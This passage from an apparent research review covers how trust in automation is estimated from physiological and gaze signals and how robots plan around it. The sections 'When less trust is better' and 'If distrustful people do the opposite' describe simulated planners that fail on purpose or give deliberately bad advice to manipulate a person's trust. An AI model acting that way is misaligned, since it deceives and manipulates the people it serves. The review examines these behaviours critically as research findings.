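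Eye tracking requires less preparation than EEG. Guo and Yang describe work by Lu and Sarter, who proposed inferring trust from measures such as fixation duration (how long the eyes rest on one spot) and scan path length (how far the gaze travels). In Lu and Sarter's simulation, participants watched six video feeds from unmanned aircraft and looked for targets with the help of automation that was either 95% or 50% reliable. Participants looked at the automation more often and for longer when it was less reliable.

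This fits the idea that people monitor a machine more closely when they doubt it. But it also fits the simpler explanation that a feed with more errors takes more work to search, so a person could check it more often just because the job requires it.

Lu and Sarter also varied whether participants received information about the automation's reliability, and found that this could affect both their trust and how they searched. Varying this information is useful because it can change what people expect without changing what the machine does. If two groups watch identical video but only one has heard that the automation is unreliable, a difference in their gaze before the first error cannot be a reaction to errors.

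In a follow-up, Lu and Sarter trained three kinds of classifier on gaze data. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, k-nearest neighbours assigns the most common label among the most similar recorded cases, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. All three can run during a task, but they depend on the training labels as much as the EEG classifiers do.

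### Labels from people's own reports

An alternative is to ask people how much they trust the machine while recording their signals, and to use their answers as labels. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) predicts drivers' trust from physiological signals. According to the TAS Library, an online research catalogue, a 2022 study by Choo and Nam used a neural network to estimate trust from EEG during a flight-like multitasking test and compared the estimates with participants' own ratings.

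In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) recorded more kinds of signal than the Purdue group. Their 12 participants supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The researchers measured heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, EEG, blood oxygen in the brain, gaze and button clicks, and participants reported their trust on a sliding scale.

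Each participant worked with four versions of the system on different days. Each version was right 67% or 84% of the time and communicated in terse, robotic language or natural language. Because the researchers varied reliability and language separately, trust could change for reasons other than the system's errors.

The study produced 2,304 observations, or 192 per person. A linear regression predicted reported trust on unseen trials with a $Q^2$ of 0.64, where

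$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (T_k - \hat{T}_k)^2}{\sum_k (T_k - \bar{T})^2}$$

and $\bar{T}$ is the average report. A model that always predicts the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. At 0.64, the typical error is 60% of the standard deviation of the reports, so if the reports varied by 20 points, predictions would typically be off by 12.

This number does not measure how well the model follows one person over time. Suppose Ruth's trust varies around 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and Omar's varies around 40 by the same amount. A model that predicts 80 for Ruth and 40 for Omar on every trial has a $Q^2$ of 0.94, although it follows no changes in either person's trust. Rindfuss and colleagues tested their model on unseen trials from the same 12 people and left tests on new people to future work. They also collected questionnaires on personality and experience, and in such a small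 group the answers could identify the person. They report that the model captured rapid changes in trust, but a separate score for changes within each person would be better evidence.

### Brain signals and fast or slow advice

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, used EEG for a different purpose. They analysed data from 17 people who wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a dimly lit landscape from a simulated drone. The participants decided whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker around the object turned red or blue to show the opinion of one of two AI assistants. The fast assistant answered at once and was right 78% of the time, and the slow one took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. Participants had 2.5 seconds to respond, and then rated their confidence in their own decision from 0 to 100.

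When the assistant was right, participants were right 87.1% of the time with fast advice and 90.3% with slow advice. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% with fast advice and 61.1% with slow advice. Baker and colleagues call the response to fast, wrong advice "blind compliance" and the response to slow, wrong advice "cognitive conflict".

The EEG classifier predicted whether the object was a target, rather than estimating trust. It did so from how activity at 16 electrodes rose and fell together, from 0.2 seconds before the marker appeared to 0.8 seconds after. The idea is that the brain may register what a person saw before the assistant's opinion changes their answer. The researchers trained the classifier only on trials the person answered correctly, so that it would not learn to reproduce mistakes.

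They then simulated teams by combining different participants' responses to the same trials. In one version, they gave faster responses more weight. In the hybrid version, they split the weight equally between these speed-weighted responses and the EEG predictions. The figures below are for trials on which the assistant was wrong.

| Assistant | Average person | EEG classifier | Team using behaviour | Team using behaviour and EEG |
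|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50.2% | 70.1% | 74.2% (eight people) | 81.8% (eight people) |
| Slow | 61.1% | 75.8% | 85.9% (four people) | 92.8% (four people) |

With slow advice, teams of eight reached 100% using behaviour alone.

The paper does not describe a trust rating. Confidence in one's own decision differs from trust, since a person may be confident because they trust the assistant or because they saw the target clearly. Following wrong advice is reliance, but in poor light with 2.5 seconds to answer, someone with modest trust might still follow the advice because they have nothing better to go on. The study may show how EEG can help a team when people rely on a machine that is wrong, but it does not show that EEG can estimate trust.

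Its claim about timing is uncertain too, because the slow assistant was also more accurate. In addition, the EEG window was fixed. If the slow assistant's delay began when the marker appeared, as the description suggests, the window closed before the advice arrived. It could then have captured the person's uninfluenced view of the object, but not a conflict with the advice. Baker and colleagues say that their program widened its time limits to capture the delayed conflict, but those limits selected trials by the person's response time and did not extend the EEG window.

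The paper is also inconsistent about workload. One part describes the same high workload in every block, while another describes alternating blocks of low and high workload. If workload did alternate, its effects could be mixed with the assistant's.

The reported 11.7 million simulated team decisions overstate the amount of evidence, because they reuse the same 17 people and the same few trials. Those people can form 24,310 different teams of eight, but no team worked together live. Each participant had 150 trials with each assistant, and the slow assistant was wrong on only about 15 of them and the fast one on about 33.

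### Separating trust from its confounds

| Study | People analysed | What the model predicted | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 23 | Reliable or faulty trial | Same people | 71.6% on 40 trials, 60.7% on 100 |
| Akash and colleagues | 45 | Reliable or faulty trial | Same people | 71.2% general, 78.6% individual |
| Rindfuss and colleagues | 12 | Reported trust | Same people | $Q^2$ of 0.64 |
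| Baker and colleagues | 17 | Target or not | Same people | 70.1% and 75.8% when the AI was wrong |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the models predicted different things. None of the four studies tested a model on people outside its training data.

Rindfuss and colleagues defend gaze and physiological signals by arguing that surveys interrupt the operator and that behaviour has causes other than trust. A sensor can supply data every second without the operator having to answer questions, so even a weakly informative one might help estimate trust between surveys.

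In the 12 people not used to choose the general features, the Purdue classifier recognised 65% of trust windows and mistook 21% of distrust windows for trust. If the labels really represented trust, an output of "trust" would multiply the odds of high trust by about 3.2, raising a belief of 0.5 to 0.76. This evidence is about as strong as an intervention in the earlier filtering example. But errors persist from one window to the next. A person who is tense about something else may look distrustful for minutes, and a filter that treated each second as independent evidence would soon give the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

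The machine could also respond wrongly if it mistakes trust for distrust. Akash and colleagues consider this error fairly harmless because the system's goal would be to increase trust. If the goal is calibrated trust, the error matters more, since the machine might reassure someone who already trusts it too much.

The sensors also have practical drawbacks. Guo and Yang object that physiological equipment can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. In the 2018 Purdue study, participants wore electrodes with conductive cream, completed a nine-minute baseline recording and kept their hands steady on a desk in a temperature-controlled room. This is less disruptive than answering a question every minute, but few working operators could do it. Eye tracking is more practical where people already sit in front of a screen.

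A better experiment would vary trust and workload separately. Suppose low trust raises a skin-conductance measure by 2 units and high workload raises it by 3. If the machine fails only when the task is hard, the measure rises by 5 units, and a classifier may attribute all of it to trust. If the researcher instead tests a reliable and an unreliable machine on both easy and hard tasks, comparing the machines at the same difficulty isolates the 2 units due to low trust.

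Those 2 units could still reflect surprise at the machine's errors. To check this, the researcher could include surprising events unrelated to the machine, such as an unexpected sound, and see whether the classifier mistakes them for distrust. Giving people different information about the same machine, as Lu and Sarter did, would change trust without changing the errors. Running several short blocks in random order would keep drift from lining up with the labels.

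Participants would rate their trust at unpredictable moments, and the researcher would use those ratings as labels. The researcher would then test the full model on people and sessions absent from training, and compare it with a model that uses only the machine's record, the task's difficulty and the person's behaviour. The sensors are worth using only if they reduce the error in predicting how each person's trust changes.

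## Robots that plan around a person's trust

A robot can use its belief about a person's trust to choose its next action. The table-clearing robot mentioned earlier moved plastic bottles before it tried a wine glass. To compute such an order, a planner has to predict how each action will change trust and how that change will affect what the person does later. The usual tool is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when part of the state is hidden.

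### The parts of a POMDP

| Part | What it is | In the table-clearing task |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything that affects what happens next | The objects left on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust, which it can't |
| Actions | The robot's options | Which object to reach for |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state | The object leaves the table, and trust changes with the outcome |
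| Observations | What the robot detects after acting | Whether the person stopped it |
| Rewards | A number for each outcome | Points for objects moved, penalties for breakages |
| Belief | A probability distribution over the hidden part | The probability of each level of trust |
| Policy | A rule that assigns an action to each belief | Which object to reach for, given the belief and the objects left |

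Trust affects the observations, because people with low trust are more likely to stop the robot. It also affects the rewards indirectly, because the robot earns no reward for an object that the person takes over. In most of these models, though, the robot gets no reward for trust itself.

The best policy maximizes the total reward over the whole task. If $x$ is the set of objects on the table and $b$ is the belief, the value of being in that position is

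$$V(x,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(x,b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid x,b,a)\, V(x',b') \Big]$$

$R$ is the expected immediate reward of action $a$. The sum covers everything the robot might observe. After each possible observation, $x'$ would be the objects and $b'$ the belief, updated by filtering. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A planner can solve the equation backwards, starting with positions where only one object is left.

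### Bottle first or glass first

Suppose a bottle and a glass are on the table, and the robot never drops anything. The bottle is worth 1 point, and the person never blocks it. The glass is worth 3 points, and the person blocks it with probability 0.8 at low trust and 0.1 at high trust. The robot's belief that trust is high is 0.3, and it would rise to 0.6 after the robot moved the bottle.

If the robot reaches for the glass now, the probability that the person lets it is

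$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

The expected score for the glass is therefore 3 × 0.41 = 1.23 points. Moving the bottle afterwards adds 1 point, for a total of 2.23. If the robot moves the bottle first, the probability for the glass rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the expected total is 1 + 3 × 0.62 = 2.86.

A robot that looks only one step ahead compares 1.23 with 1 and takes the glass first, so it scores 0.63 points less over the two steps than a robot that plans for both. With a discount factor below about 0.27, the planner would also take the glass first, because the second step would count for too little.

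The belief rises to 0.6 entirely because of the transition model. That figure would follow, for example, if a success never lowered high trust and raised low trust to high trust with probability 3/7. The robot learns nothing about trust from being allowed to move the bottle, because the person would have allowed it at either level.

### Learning the model from online participants

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues, applies this approach to a table with three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot earns 1 point for moving a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses nothing for dropping a bottle, 4 points for dropping the can and 9 for breaking the glass. If the person steps in and moves the object, the team gets no points.

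To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people online and kept data from 222. Participants knew the point values. At each step, they watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, and watched the outcome. Before the task and after every step, they also answered four questions about their trust, and the researchers averaged their answers into a score from 1 to 7. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other.

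The transition model is a first-order rule with separate coefficients for each event $e$, such as "moved a bottle" or "broke the glass":

$$T_{k+1} \sim N(\alpha_e T_k + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e^2)$$

In the fitted model, successes raised trust, especially when it was low, and failures lowered it, especially when it was high. An intervention left trust unchanged or slightly lower.

The second part of the model links trust to behaviour. A person with trust $T$ thinks the robot will succeed with object $j$ with probability $p_j$, which rises with trust, and leaves the robot alone with probability

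$$P(\text{leave alone}) = S\big(p_j r_j^{S} + (1-p_j)\, r_j^{F}\big)$$

where $S$ is the same S-shaped function as in OPTIMo, and $r_j^{S}$ and $r_j^{F}$ are the points for success and failure. For the glass, a person who expects success 90% of the time leaves the robot alone with probability 0.86. At 75% the probability is 0.5, and at 60% it is 0.14. The glass therefore depends heavily on trust.

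The formula is less convincing for bottles. It predicts that even someone certain the robot will succeed would stop it from moving a bottle 27% of the time, because only 1 point is at stake. Including trust also added at least three parameters but improved the fit only slightly, raising the log-likelihood (higher is better) from −156.4 to −153.4.

### The experiments with a reliable robot

Chen and colleagues compared two policies, first on 201 new online participants and then on 20 people who worked beside a real robot arm. The short-sighted policy ignored trust and took the objects in order of their points, starting with the glass, then the can and then the bottles. The trust-aware policy started with the bottles and left the glass until last. It estimated trust from the model, without access to the questionnaire answers. To keep the comparison simple, the robot always succeeded.

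| | Online (101 and 100 people) | Real robot (10 and 10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fewer interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |
| Difference in team score, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Both score differences were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger with the real robot because online participants only watched videos and some paid little attention.

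The experiments show that the order matters, but they don't show how much the robot gained from estimating trust. A robot that always moved the bottles, then the can, then the glass, without modeling the person, might have scored just as well. A fairer test would include such a robot, or use tasks in which the best order differs from person to person.

Trust rose similarly under both policies, even though people stopped the short-sighted robot more often. One reason may be that early successes raised trust more than later ones, so the short-sighted robot gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it move the glass at the start. When Chen and colleagues refitted the model with separate rules for the first two steps and the last three, the planner moved the can second instead of fourth, because a success there would raise trust more.

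### When less trust is better

With a robot that always succeeds, every intervention is a waste, so more trust can only help. The situation changes if the robot is likely to fail. Suppose the robot in the two-object example breaks the glass 90% of the time, at a cost of 9 points. If the person leaves it alone, the expected result is

$$0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7.8$$

Moving the bottle first now lowers the expected total from about −2.2 (with the glass first) to about −3.8, because the chance that the person lets the robot take the glass rises from 0.41 to 0.62.

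Chen and colleagues found the same reversal in simulation when they set the chance of failure with the glass to 0.9. The planner put the glass first, since people are most likely to intervene before they have learned to trust the robot.

They then allowed the planner to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points. The best policy now lowers trust deliberately. The robot first reaches for the can, mainly to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person intervenes, trust is probably low already, so the robot goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person doesn't intervene, trust is probably high, so the robot deliberately fails with the bottles and reaches for the glass last, when the person is more likely to stop it.

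The smaller reward for bottles helps explain this behaviour. The robot loses 0.9 points by failing with all three bottles, which is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass. At the original 1 point per bottle, that likelihood would have to rise by at least 38 percentage points.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues computed a policy that maximizes trust. It starts with the glass, because if the person intervenes early, the robot avoids a failure that would damage trust. In 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, it averaged −1.67 points, compared with −1.33 for the policy that maximizes the team's score. The difference is only a tenth of a standard deviation, but it shows that raising trust can lower performance when the robot is likely to err.

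No participant has interacted with the robot that fails on purpose, and it may not work as computed. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, and learned the transition model from people who had no reason to suspect deception. Someone who noticed that the robot was dropping bottles deliberately might react quite differently to the next failure.

The deliberate failures also give a false impression of the robot. The person should distrust it with glasses but not with bottles, and dropping bottles lowers trust in both. The planner can't account for this because its model has only one level of trust for all the robot's tasks, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. They chose deliberate failure partly because their robot arm could not speak. A robot that could tell the person it often breaks glasses would have a more honest option, although they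 point out that people may ignore a warning from a machine that has long worked well.

### When to ask for help

A robot can also avoid a likely failure by asking its supervisor to do the job. Researchers at Michigan State University studied this choice in work that first appeared in 2024. Their robot, an arm on a mobile base, collected objects from shelves while a supervisor watched. The robot could try by itself or ask the supervisor to take over with a joystick, and the supervisor could also interrupt an attempt. The robot's attempts succeeded 97% of the time on easy tasks and 75% on hard ones.

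The researchers first recorded 39 students supervising the robot for 71 trials each, and kept the data from 33 of them. The robot asked for help at random, on 10% of easy tasks and 33% of hard ones. They then fitted a hidden Markov model with two levels of trust to the students' actions and the trial results. The model's probabilities also depend on task difficulty, the robot's action and the outcome.

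In the fitted model, supervisors almost never interrupt an attempt at an easy task. On hard tasks they interrupt 6% of attempts when trust is high and 57% when it is low. Trust starts high with probability 0.82 and changes as follows:

| Event | Chance that high trust becomes low | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, robot succeeds | 0 | 0 |
| Easy task, robot fails | 0.71 | 0 |
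| Easy task, robot asks for help | 0 | 0 |
| Hard task, robot succeeds | 0 | 0.64 |
| Hard task, robot fails | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Hard task, robot asks for help | 0 | 0.13 |

A failure reduces trust more on an easy task than on a hard one, and only a success on a hard task repairs trust much. The researchers also conclude that a robot may increase trust by asking for help with hard tasks. The evidence is weak, because the estimate of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.17 and is almost the same as the estimate for a failure. The clearer benefit of asking is that the robot avoids the risk of failing.

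The policy computed from this model never asks for help with an easy task. It asks for help with a hard one unless the belief in high trust is above about 0.73. At the start the belief is 0.82, so the robot tries by itself. If it fails, the belief falls to

$$0.82 \times 0.67 + 0.18 \times 0.12 \approx 0.57$$

and the robot asks for help with the next hard task. Each request closes 13% of the gap between the belief and 1, so the belief goes to 0.63, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.75, and after four requests the robot tries a hard task by itself again. Successes on easy tasks in between make no difference.

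This recovery depends entirely on the uncertain value of 0.13. If requests for help did not actually restore trust, the robot would start trying hard tasks again while trust was still low, and supervisors would often interrupt it. If the designer set the value to zero and kept the same threshold, one failure on a hard task would make the robot ask for help with every later hard task.

A second experiment compared this policy with the best policy that ignores trust. Supervisors had interrupted only 18% of attempts at hard tasks on average, so the policy that ignores trust never asks for help. The trust-aware policy led to better team performance. Participants also trusted the robot more after working with it under the trust-aware policy. Their average questionnaire score was 50.7, compared with 44.9 under the other policy and 44.0 before the experiment. The difference between the two policies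 was statistically significant.

The trust-aware robot probably also failed less often, because it gave some of the hard tasks to the supervisor. Fewer failures alone could have raised trust. A third robot that asked for help equally often, but at random times, would have shown whether asking when trust is low makes a difference.

The researchers also checked whether their model's hidden state represented trust. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 each time the robot cleared a shelf, and the model did not use these ratings. The median estimated probability of high trust rose with the rating, which supports the researchers' interpretation. But the estimates varied widely between people who gave middling ratings, and nobody gave a rating below 3.

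Supervisors often have other work to do. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave them a second task, following a moving target, and modelled their engagement along with their trust. Supervisors were more likely to interrupt hard tasks when their trust and engagement were both low. This version uses model predictive control instead of a POMDP. The controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It did better than a baseline policy for most participants.

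### If distrustful people do the opposite

All these policies depend on an assumed link between trust and behaviour. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) used a simulation to show how much a planner's choices can change with that link. A robot scans 15 sites in turn for threats and advises a person at each one whether to put on heavy protective gear. Going in without the gear is dangerous if there is a threat, but wearing it wastes time if there isn't.

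In both versions of the simulation, the person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. The versions differ in what happens the rest of the time:

- In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and decides from an earlier, less accurate report about the site.
- In the reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot advises.

Suppose the robot is certain that there is a threat, and the person's trust is 0.2. Guo and colleagues' weights for injury and lost time give a cost of 61 with gear and 110 without it. If the earlier report puts the danger at 60%, the expected costs are:

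| Advice | Person ignores distrusted advice | Person does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Wear the gear | 76.7 | 100.2 |
| Don't wear the gear | 86.5 | 70.8 |

The robot does better by giving good advice if the person ignores advice they distrust. But if the person responds to distrust by doing the opposite of what it advises, the robot does better by giving bad advice, because the person then wears the gear 80% of the time.

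The problem gets worse over several sites, because a person who finds out that the advice was wrong trusts the robot even less and is more likely to do the opposite next time. For the planner, a person who reliably does the opposite is as useful as one who reliably obeys. Guo and colleagues use the Beta model of trust and count a failure twice as much as a success, so trust falls faster than it grows. Even at a trust of 0.5, where good and bad advice work equally well at the current site, the planner therefore prefers to give bad advice, which they call manipulation.

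Their remedy is to add a bonus to the reward whenever the robot's action increases trust:

$$R_t(k) = R_m(k) + \lambda(k)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{trust increases at site } k], \qquad \lambda(k) = \frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}$$

$R_m$ is the ordinary reward for the mission. The bonus is about 30 at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. In the example above, bad advice saves 29.4 points, so the bonus at the first site would just outweigh that saving. With the bonus, the planner gives good advice in most situations as long as several sites remain, even if trust starts slightly below 0.5. At the last site, it still gives bad advice when trust is low.

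The bonus costs almost nothing if trust starts high. With an accurate robot and initial trust of 0.67, it lowered the average mission score from −798 to −801 for people who do the opposite. When initial trust was 0.33, the results over 10,000 simulated missions per condition were as follows:

| Planner assumes that distrustful people | Distrustful people really | Score and final trust without the bonus | Score and final trust with the bonus |
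|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −768, 0.22 | −833, 0.35 |
| Do the opposite | Ignore the advice | −809, 0.22 | −763, 0.35 |
| Ignore the advice | Do the opposite | −878, 0.48 | −877, 0.48 |
| Ignore the advice | Ignore the advice | −711, 0.48 | −713, 0.48 |

In the first row, the remedy lowers the score by 65 points, and the person still ends with fairly low trust. In the second row, where the planner is wrong about the person, the bonus raises the score by 46 points because the bad advice was not working anyway.

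A wrong assumption in either direction loses about 100 points. If the designer cared only about the mission score and did not use the bonus, assuming reverse psychology would be worthwhile only if at least 47% of distrustful people did the opposite. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but their study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how common this is with robots.

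A planner could instead learn which link applies. Suppose the robot recommends gear, trust is 0.2 and the earlier report gave a 90% chance of danger. A person who ignores distrusted advice would wear the gear 92% of the time, but a person who does the opposite of distrusted advice would wear it only 20% of the time. A few sites like this would be enough to tell the two apart, provided the estimate of trust was roughly right.

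The disuse model does not guarantee good behaviour either. The planner favours high trust under this model because it treats the robot's scan as more accurate than the earlier report. When Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the earlier report as more accurate, it favoured low trust, so that people would follow their own judgement. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) uses a refined version of the disuse model, in which a "rationality coefficient" describes how people choose when they ignore the advice. The coefficient is zero for someone who chooses at random and high for someone who nearly always picks the better option. The best plan then depends partly on how good each person's own judgement is.

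### How much trust to aim for

Guo and colleagues reward the robot for increasing trust, whereas Chen and colleagues reward it only for the team's results. Some researchers have recently looked for a compromise. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studies a self-driving car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same human driver. If the car is always cautious, the driver learns that it will give way and stops letting it in. Earlier planners prevented this by making the car unpredictable, which reduced people's trust.

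The BAIT planner weighs the two aims against each other:

$$C = \beta\, C_{\text{influence}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$

The planner applies one penalty that is high when the driver sees the car as easy to exploit, and another that is high when the car behaves erratically. A designer balances them by setting $\beta$ between 0, for trust alone, and 1, for influence alone. Performance on the current merge is a separate requirement that the planner can't sacrifice for either goal. In a user study, the car performed about as well as unpredictable cars, and people trusted it significantly more.

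The planner, however, uses predictable movement as a stand-in for trustworthiness instead of estimating trust directly. Its hidden state includes how assertive the driver thinks the car is. Predictability is a reasonable stand-in when merging, because a driver mainly needs to know what the car will do. It would work poorly for the robot with the wine glass, which could move predictably and still usually break the glass.

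*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), a position paper, argues for "trust satisficing", in which a robot aims for enough trust to complete the task rather than as much as possible. The amount would vary with the situation, and people would remain responsible for decisions that involve value judgements. The assistance-seeking policy already has something similar, a trust threshold of 0.73 above which more trust doesn't change what the robot does. But a minimum protects only against undertrust, so for a robot that usually breaks the glass, the designer would also need to set a maximum for each kind of object.

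## Systems that adjust explanations, warnings and autonomy

A machine can also respond to a person's trust by showing more or less of its evidence, sending a warning, or handing some of the work back to the person, without changing the order of its tasks. This turns the estimation loop into a control loop, in which the program compares the estimated trust with what the machine can currently do, chooses a correction, and uses the person's response to update the estimate.

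The simplest comparison is a subtraction. If $\hat{T}_k$ is the estimated trust and $C_k$ is the machine's present capability, both from 0 to 100, the gap is

$$g_k = \hat{T}_k - C_k$$

Suppose fog lowers a car's capability from 80 to 50 while the driver's estimated trust stays at 75. The gap between trust and capability rises from −5 to 25. If the designer tolerates gaps of up to 10 points, the car sends no message in clear weather and warns the driver in fog. If the warning lowers estimated trust to 58, the gap falls to 8 and the warnings stop.

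Subtracting trust and capability from one another only works if both are on the same scale, and they may not be. Some designers avoid this by comparing outcomes or choices instead.

### Controlling transparency

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) varies a robot's transparency to save time. Participants searched simulated buildings, each with a 50% chance of containing gunmen. Before each search, a robot surveyed the building and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but anyone in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time, which participants did not know.

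At low transparency, the robot showed only whether it had detected gunmen and which armour it recommended. Medium transparency added a bar showing the danger level from the robot's sensor. High transparency showed all of this plus seven thermal images from inside the building.

When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice takes an average of

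$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 23 = 9 \text{ seconds}$$

The same calculation gives the other average search times:

| Robot recommends | Person follows the advice | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

Someone with no other evidence should therefore wear heavy armour every time, which takes 7 seconds per building, compared with an average of 8 seconds for always following the robot. Someone who could always tell from the images whether there were gunmen would average 5 seconds.

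The controller uses a POMDP with two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. Trust affects whether the person follows the recommendation, and workload affects how long they take to answer. Both can change at each building, with probabilities that depend on the recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the level of transparency. Akash and colleagues estimated these probabilities using data from 196 online participants, who each searched 15 buildings at each transparency level.

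In the fitted model, trust starts high with probability 0.87, and workload starts high with probability 0.69. People take an average of 0.7 seconds to answer under low workload and 3 seconds under high workload. In most situations, high transparency is the level most likely to turn high trust into low trust, which the researchers attribute to people avoiding the robot's errors. High transparency is also the most likely to keep workload high. But low transparency is more likely to do so than medium, perhaps because it gives people too little information to decide.

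The model's trust levels are almost the same as the participants' choices to follow or reject advice, so the controller tracks something closer to reliance than to an attitude. A person with high trust follows the advice with probability 0.979, and a person with low trust rejects it with probability 0.997. If the belief in high trust is 0.5, following the advice once raises it to 0.997 and rejecting it once lowers it to 0.02. Someone who generally trusts the robot but rejects light armour because they see a gunman in one image would count as having low trust.

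### What the controller gained and lost

The controller tries to minimise a weighted sum of two times:

$$\text{cost} = \zeta \times \text{search time} + (1-\zeta) \times \text{response time}$$

Search time includes any injury penalty. Akash and colleagues computed policies for three values of $\zeta$. At 0.50, a second of searching and a second of deciding count equally. At 0.91, a second of searching counts about 10 times as much as a second of deciding, and at 0.95 it counts 19 times as much.

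To choose a display, the controller weights each display's expected loss in each hidden state by the probability it assigns to that state. It uses a shortcut called Q-MDP, which assumes that the hidden states will become known after the next action. This makes the calculation much faster, but it also means the controller never chooses a display to learn more about the person.

With $\zeta$ at 0.50, the policy never shows the thermal images and mostly uses medium transparency. The other two policies show the images when high trust is very likely, so that the person can check the advice before following it.

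The search-time part of the cost function assumes that people with a given level of trust are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, even though the main benefit of the images is that they help people tell the two apart. Under this assumption, the best possible average is 7 seconds per building, which a person gets by rejecting every recommendation of light armour and accepting every recommendation of heavy armour. Someone who read the images perfectly would average 5 seconds, but the controller cannot represent this, so it may undervalue the images.

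Akash and colleagues tested the policies in two online experiments, with 100 and 97 participants after exclusions. Among the fixed displays, high transparency led to the best decisions, while low and medium transparency led to faster answers. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed high and fixed low transparency on both measures. The policy with $\zeta$ at 0.91 led to better decisions but slower answers than fixed medium transparency. The display had a statistically significant effect on both measures, but the tests compared all the displays at once, so they don't show which ones differed.

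The adaptive policies thus compromised between speed and good decisions rather than improving both. A robot that showed the images at random for half the buildings might also have produced results between the extremes. The experiments didn't include that comparison, so they don't show that estimating trust was useful.

### When more information hurts

The thermal images can save at most 3 seconds per building for someone who would otherwise follow the robot every time, so they slow that person down if studying them takes longer than that. In the fitted model, moving from low to high workload adds 2.3 seconds to the average answer, which would use up most of the saving. Akash and colleagues also cite research in which too much detail distracted people from what mattered, and an argument that information can lower trust if people cannot interpret it or act on it.

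Information can also strengthen misplaced trust. The bar at medium transparency showed the danger level measured by the robot's own sensor, so if the robot missed a gunman, the bar read low and appeared to confirm the mistake. The thermal images gave people evidence they could judge for themselves. A display that repeats the machine's conclusion in another form may persuade people without helping them detect errors.

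According to the University of Michigan's *Building trust between driverless car and driver*, drivers trusted an automated car more when its messages gave them a better idea of whether they would need to take over. This is good if the car deserves more trust, but if drivers already trust it too much, the designer needs messages that improve their awareness without reassuring them further.

### Cues for people who rely too much

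People also have to keep checking a continuous display, which can add to their workload. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* explains that this is partly why researchers have turned to systems that show information only when the person seems to need it.

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* sets out one such method. Okamura and Yamada define overtrust by two conditions:

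$$P_{\text{trust}} > \hat{P}_{\text{man}} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}$$

$P_{\text{auto}}$ is the probability that the machine does the task correctly, and $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the person's estimate of it. $P_{\text{man}}$ is the probability that the person does the task correctly by hand, and $\hat{P}_{\text{man}}$ is the person's estimate of that, which is their self-confidence. Overtrust means the person thinks the machine is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse, and undertrust is the reverse.

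The program infers the left-hand condition from the person's choice, since someone who uses the machine presumably expects it to do better than they would. The designer has to supply the right-hand condition. If a person is right 85% of the time and the machine only 50%, choosing the machine counts as overtrust.

This avoids placing trust on a scale, but it changes what overtrust means. Someone who believes the machine is right 95% of the time, when it is actually right 90% of the time, trusts it slightly too much. But if she would be right only 75% of the time by hand, using the machine is still the better choice, and the method doesn't interrupt her.

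The method can also misidentify which belief is mistaken. Another person might know that the machine is right only half the time but wrongly think he would do even worse by hand. His trust is calibrated and his self-confidence is too low, but the method detects overtrust. A cue that lowered his opinion of the machine could improve his choice while making his trust less accurate.

Okamura and Yamada tested the method online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. They knew that people inspecting by hand were right 75% of the time on average. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints, but its accuracy fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began. An on-screen indicator always showed the automatic inspection's current reliability.

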